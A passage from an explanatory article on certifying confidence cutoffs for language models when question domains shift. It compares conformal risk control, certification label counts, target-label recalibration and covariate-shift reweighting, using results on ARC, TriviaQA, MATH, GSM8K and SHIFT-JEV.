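With 25 labels, the system could not answer anything, because even 25 right answers out of 25 leave an upper bound of 11.3% on the error rate. From 100 labels on, using ARC questions alone worked much better than pooling them with MMLU-Pro questions, which added many wrong answers that had little to do with how the model performs on ARC.

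In a second test, which moved the cutoff from Natural Questions to TriviaQA, the system answered no questions under any strategy. The paper concludes that open-ended question-answering datasets are too incompatible for a cutoff to be moved between them. But a mismatch with Natural Questions can't explain why one of the strategies failed, because it used only TriviaQA labels, up to 500 of them.

The more likely explanation is that the models could not meet a 10% limit on TriviaQA with any cutoff on this score. With 500 labelled questions, the uncorrected bound would pass if the 29 highest-scoring answers contained no errors, so there must have been errors even among those. The models may have known too little trivia, the score may have ranked their answers badly, or the grading may have rejected correct answers that were worded differently. The paper reports no TriviaQA accuracy that would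 help decide between these causes. Testing whether a cutoff carries over requires a target domain where some cutoff works.

### The same certification rule with two scores

*SHIFT-JEV* tested small models that choose from a list of options, for example to sort a customer's message by topic. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen3-0.6B and Qwen3-4B three times each. They certified cutoffs at 90% confidence on four familiar tasks and two others that stood in for unfamiliar material, then tested them on nine other question sets, including banking requests with 77 possible labels, financial news with 20, and MMLU. Three versions of a model and nine test sets make 27 tests, which are not independent because the versions share the same questions.

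The table compares two scores on the nine test sets, under the same certification rule with a 10% limit. One is the highest probability the model gave to any option. The other is a learned score that also uses the spread of the probabilities, the top option's lead and the number of options. Neither score is black-box.

| Model and score | Tests over the 10% limit | Average coverage | Average selective error | AURC (lower is better) |
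|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B, highest probability | 15 of 27 | 43% | 16.0% | 0.229 |
| Qwen3-0.6B, learned score | 5 of 27 | 38% | 6.4% | 0.228 |
| Qwen3-4B, highest probability | 5 of 27 | 56% | 7.7% | 0.090 |
| Qwen3-4B, learned score | 3 of 27 | 56% | 4.8% | 0.096 |

For the smaller model, the two scores had almost the same AURC, but the learned score broke the limit only a third as often, a difference that comparing AURC alone would have missed. The learned score was hardly better at ranking answers within a test set, but its values were more comparable across test sets, probably because it took the number of options into account.

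The choice of calibration questions also mattered, but its effect differed between the models. When the researchers certified the learned score on the four familiar tasks alone, violations fell from five to four for the smaller model and rose from three to six for the larger. They then certified one cutoff on the familiar tasks and another on the two stand-in tasks, and applied the stricter one everywhere. This left three violations for the smaller model and two for the larger. They found this rule while analysing the results and say it still needs confirmation.

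A low violation count can also be misleading. At a 5% limit, certifying cutoffs on the familiar tasks led to almost no violations, because in most runs no cutoff qualified and the system answered nothing.

*SHIFT-JEV* states that no guarantee is possible for kinds of shift that the calibration data do not represent. Its full system includes a monitor that switches to a stricter cutoff when incoming questions seem to have changed. In simulated question streams that switched to MMLU halfway through, the monitored system exceeded the limit in 44% of streams for the smaller model, compared with 98% for a system with one fixed cutoff. For the larger model, the figures were 84% and 100%. Many of the errors on MMLU were made with high confidence, and a stricter cutoff removes few of those.

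### Resetting the cutoff with target labels

The dependable remedy is to label some questions from the new domain and choose the cutoff again. Gu and colleagues first transferred cutoffs between GSM8K and MATH unchanged. With a 10% target, the confident-error rates ranged from 0.1% to 40.9%. They then reset the cutoffs by applying conformal risk control to 25, 50 or 100 labelled questions from the target dataset. The selective error in the table is calculated from the average error and coverage.

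| Model and target | Confident-error rate, 25 labels | Coverage, 25 labels | Selective error, 25 labels | Confident-error rate, 50 labels | Confident-error rate, 100 labels | Coverage, 100 labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B, MATH | 5.4% | 62% | 9% | 8.9% | 8.4% | 72% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, GSM8K | 8.5% | 68% | 13% | 10.8% | 10.4% | 76% |
| R1-Qwen-1.5B, MATH | 8.4% | 41% | 20% | 11.6% | 11.3% | 55% |
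| R1-Qwen-1.5B, GSM8K | 6.6% | 86% | 8% | 7.9% | 8.7% | 93% |
| Gemma-4-E4B, MATH | 6.1% | 19% | 32% | 6.0% | 7.0% | 22% |
| Gemma-4-E4B, GSM8K | 6.4% | 91% | 7% | 7.5% | 8.4% | 98% |

With 25 labels, the average error was below 10% in all six cases. Resetting also loosened cutoffs that had been too strict. For example, it raised the share of GSM8K questions that Gemma answered from 9% with the MATH cutoff to 91%.

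Some averages rose above 10% when there were more labels, partly because of rounding. With 25 labels, the rule allows one wrong answer, because two would give 3/26, or 11.5%. The guarantee is therefore really 2/26, or 7.7%. With 50 labels, the rule allows four wrong answers and the guarantee is 9.8%, which is so close to 10% that the average of a limited number of draws can exceed 10% by chance.

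Gemma's confident-error rate of 6.1% on MATH is much less reassuring than it looks, because the system met its target largely by abstaining. It answered only 19% of the questions, and about a third of those answers were wrong. Resetting the cutoff with new labels cannot fix this, because so many of Gemma's wrong answers on MATH are unanimous.

A developer gets only one small set of labels, and the result with that set can also differ from the average. With 20 labels and a 10% target, Gemma's confident-error rate on MATH averaged 8.6%, but it was above 10% for 45% of the label sets, and for another 35% the system answered nothing.

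*SHIFT-JEV* recertified cutoffs with 160 labels from each new domain, after training the model further on that domain. This worked well for a set of customer requests, where the smaller model answered 44.5% with an error of 4.5%, and the larger one answered 67% with an error of 3.5%. It failed on the financial news, where the smaller model answered only five of 400 questions and got two wrong, and the larger one answered 22 of 300 and got six wrong. A cutoff that let through so few questions could hardly have been certified with 160 labels, so the system had probably mistaken these questions for another domain and used that domain's cutoff. The system answered none of the banking requests. The paper calls certification on 160 questions fragile.

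### How many labels it takes

The smallest useful number of labels follows from the best possible case, in which no answer that passes the cutoff is wrong. For conformal risk control, the rule then becomes 1/(*n* + 1) ≤ *α*, or

*n* ≥ 1/*α* − 1

A 10% target requires at least nine labelled questions, and a 5% target requires at least 19. With fewer, the system declines every question. Gu and colleagues found that in most of their hardest setups, coverage with about 20 labels was close to coverage with 200. On the hardest MATH problems with a 5% target, though, coverage kept rising up to 200 labels.

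Certification needs more. If the real error rate were *α*, the chance of seeing *n* right answers in a row would be (1 − *α*)*ⁿ*. For 95% confidence this has to be at most 5%, which gives

*n* ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − *α*)

For a 10% limit, the result is 28.4, so the developer needs 29 error-free answers. The table also shows how many answers the developer needs when some are wrong.

| Limit | Conformal risk control: fewest labelled questions | Certification: answers needed with no errors | With one error | With five errors |
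|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | 29 | 46 | 103 |
| 5% | 19 | 59 | 93 | 208 |
| 1% | 99 | 299 | 473 | 1,049 |

The certification columns include only answers that pass the cutoff, so the developer has to label more questions than the columns show. If 40% of questions pass, getting 29 answers requires about 73 labelled questions. The figures are also for a single cutoff. With a Bonferroni correction for 100 cutoffs, certifying a 10% limit requires 73 error-free answers instead of 29. A system whose real selective error is about 5% needs around 100 answers to have an even chance of being certified at the 10% limit, since it will typically make five errors in 100 answers.

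The labels have to be accurate, too. Salem and colleagues flipped calibration labels at random. Flipping 5% of them cut Qwen's coverage on ARC from 85% to 57%, and flipping 10% cut it to 8.5%. The error rate stayed within the limit both times. Most answers that pass a good cutoff are right, so random flips mostly mark right answers as wrong, which makes the cutoff stricter.

Automatic grading can have the same effect. Of 1,300 MATH questions, Gu and colleagues found 35 on which all 16 of Qwen3-14B's solutions gave an answer that the grader rejected. At least 24 of those answers were correct. With a 2% target, the system declined every question for 90% of the calibration sets, mainly because of grading mistakes. For open-ended medical questions, where one answer can be worded in many ways, checking the grader may help as much as getting more labels.

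### Reweighting source questions

Since target labels are expensive, a developer may want to get more out of the source labels. One way is to count source questions more heavily if they resemble the target. Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, adapted conformal methods to do this. Each labelled case with input *x* receives the weight

*w*(*x*) = frequency of *x* in the target / frequency of *x* in the source

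Suppose that half of the source questions are short and half are long. At some cutoff, the system gives wrong answers to 2% of the short ones and 12% of the long ones, so its confident-error rate is 7%. In the target, 20% of questions are short and 80% are long. The weights are then 0.2/0.5 = 0.4 and 0.8/0.5 = 1.6, and the weighted error is

0.5 × 0.4 × 2% + 0.5 × 1.6 × 12% = 10%

This figure is correct for the target if short and long questions are each as hard there as in the source. The developer needs enough target questions to estimate the weights, but doesn't need labels for them.

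Tibshirani and colleagues tested the method on 1,503 measurements of noise from aircraft wings. They built intervals that should contain the true noise level 90% of the time. When they resampled the test data to favour certain conditions, ordinary intervals contained it only 82.2% of the time, while weighted intervals contained it 90.8% of the time. Because they had created the shift themselves, they could use the exact weights, which a developer with real questions would have to estimate.

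The results also varied more from trial to trial, because weighting reduces the amount of information in the labels. A common estimate of the effective number of labels is

(sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights)

In the example with short and long questions, 200 labels count for about 147. If only ten of the 200 source questions resemble the target and carry nearly all the weight, the 200 labels count for about ten, far fewer than the 29 answers needed for certification.

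According to *Conformal prediction beyond exchangeability* (2022), the method requires that the weights be exact or close to it and that the outcome for a given input have the same probabilities in both domains. Liu and colleagues' error check also relies on the second condition, the covariate-shift assumption. Suppose the long questions in the target are about medicine and the system answers 30% of them wrongly instead of 12%. The real confident-error rate is then 24.4%, but the weighted estimate is still 10%. Unlabelled questions do not reveal the problem, because the weights depend only on how many questions are short or long.

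How well weighting works depends heavily on what counts as the input. If the input is the full text of the question, the covariate-shift assumption is nearly always true, because a fixed model has the same chance of answering a given question correctly in either domain. But weighting also requires the source to contain every kind of target question, and a trivia set contains few questions about drug doses. A coarser description, such as the question's length or the confidence score, makes the two domains overlap. However, the same length or score can then correspond to very different chances of a correct answer in the two domains, as BERT's probabilities did on SQuAD and the other datasets, and weighting by the score would not correct for that.

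Language-model researchers have begun to use reweighting despite these problems. *SHIFT-JEV* lists an earlier method that weights calibration questions by their similarity to the new domain, and describes its guarantee on the error as only partial. Salem and colleagues estimated weights for their MMLU-Pro questions before moving Llama's cutoff to ARC. Coverage rose from 28.8% to 37.8%, whereas 100 labelled ARC questions alone raised it to 55.9%.
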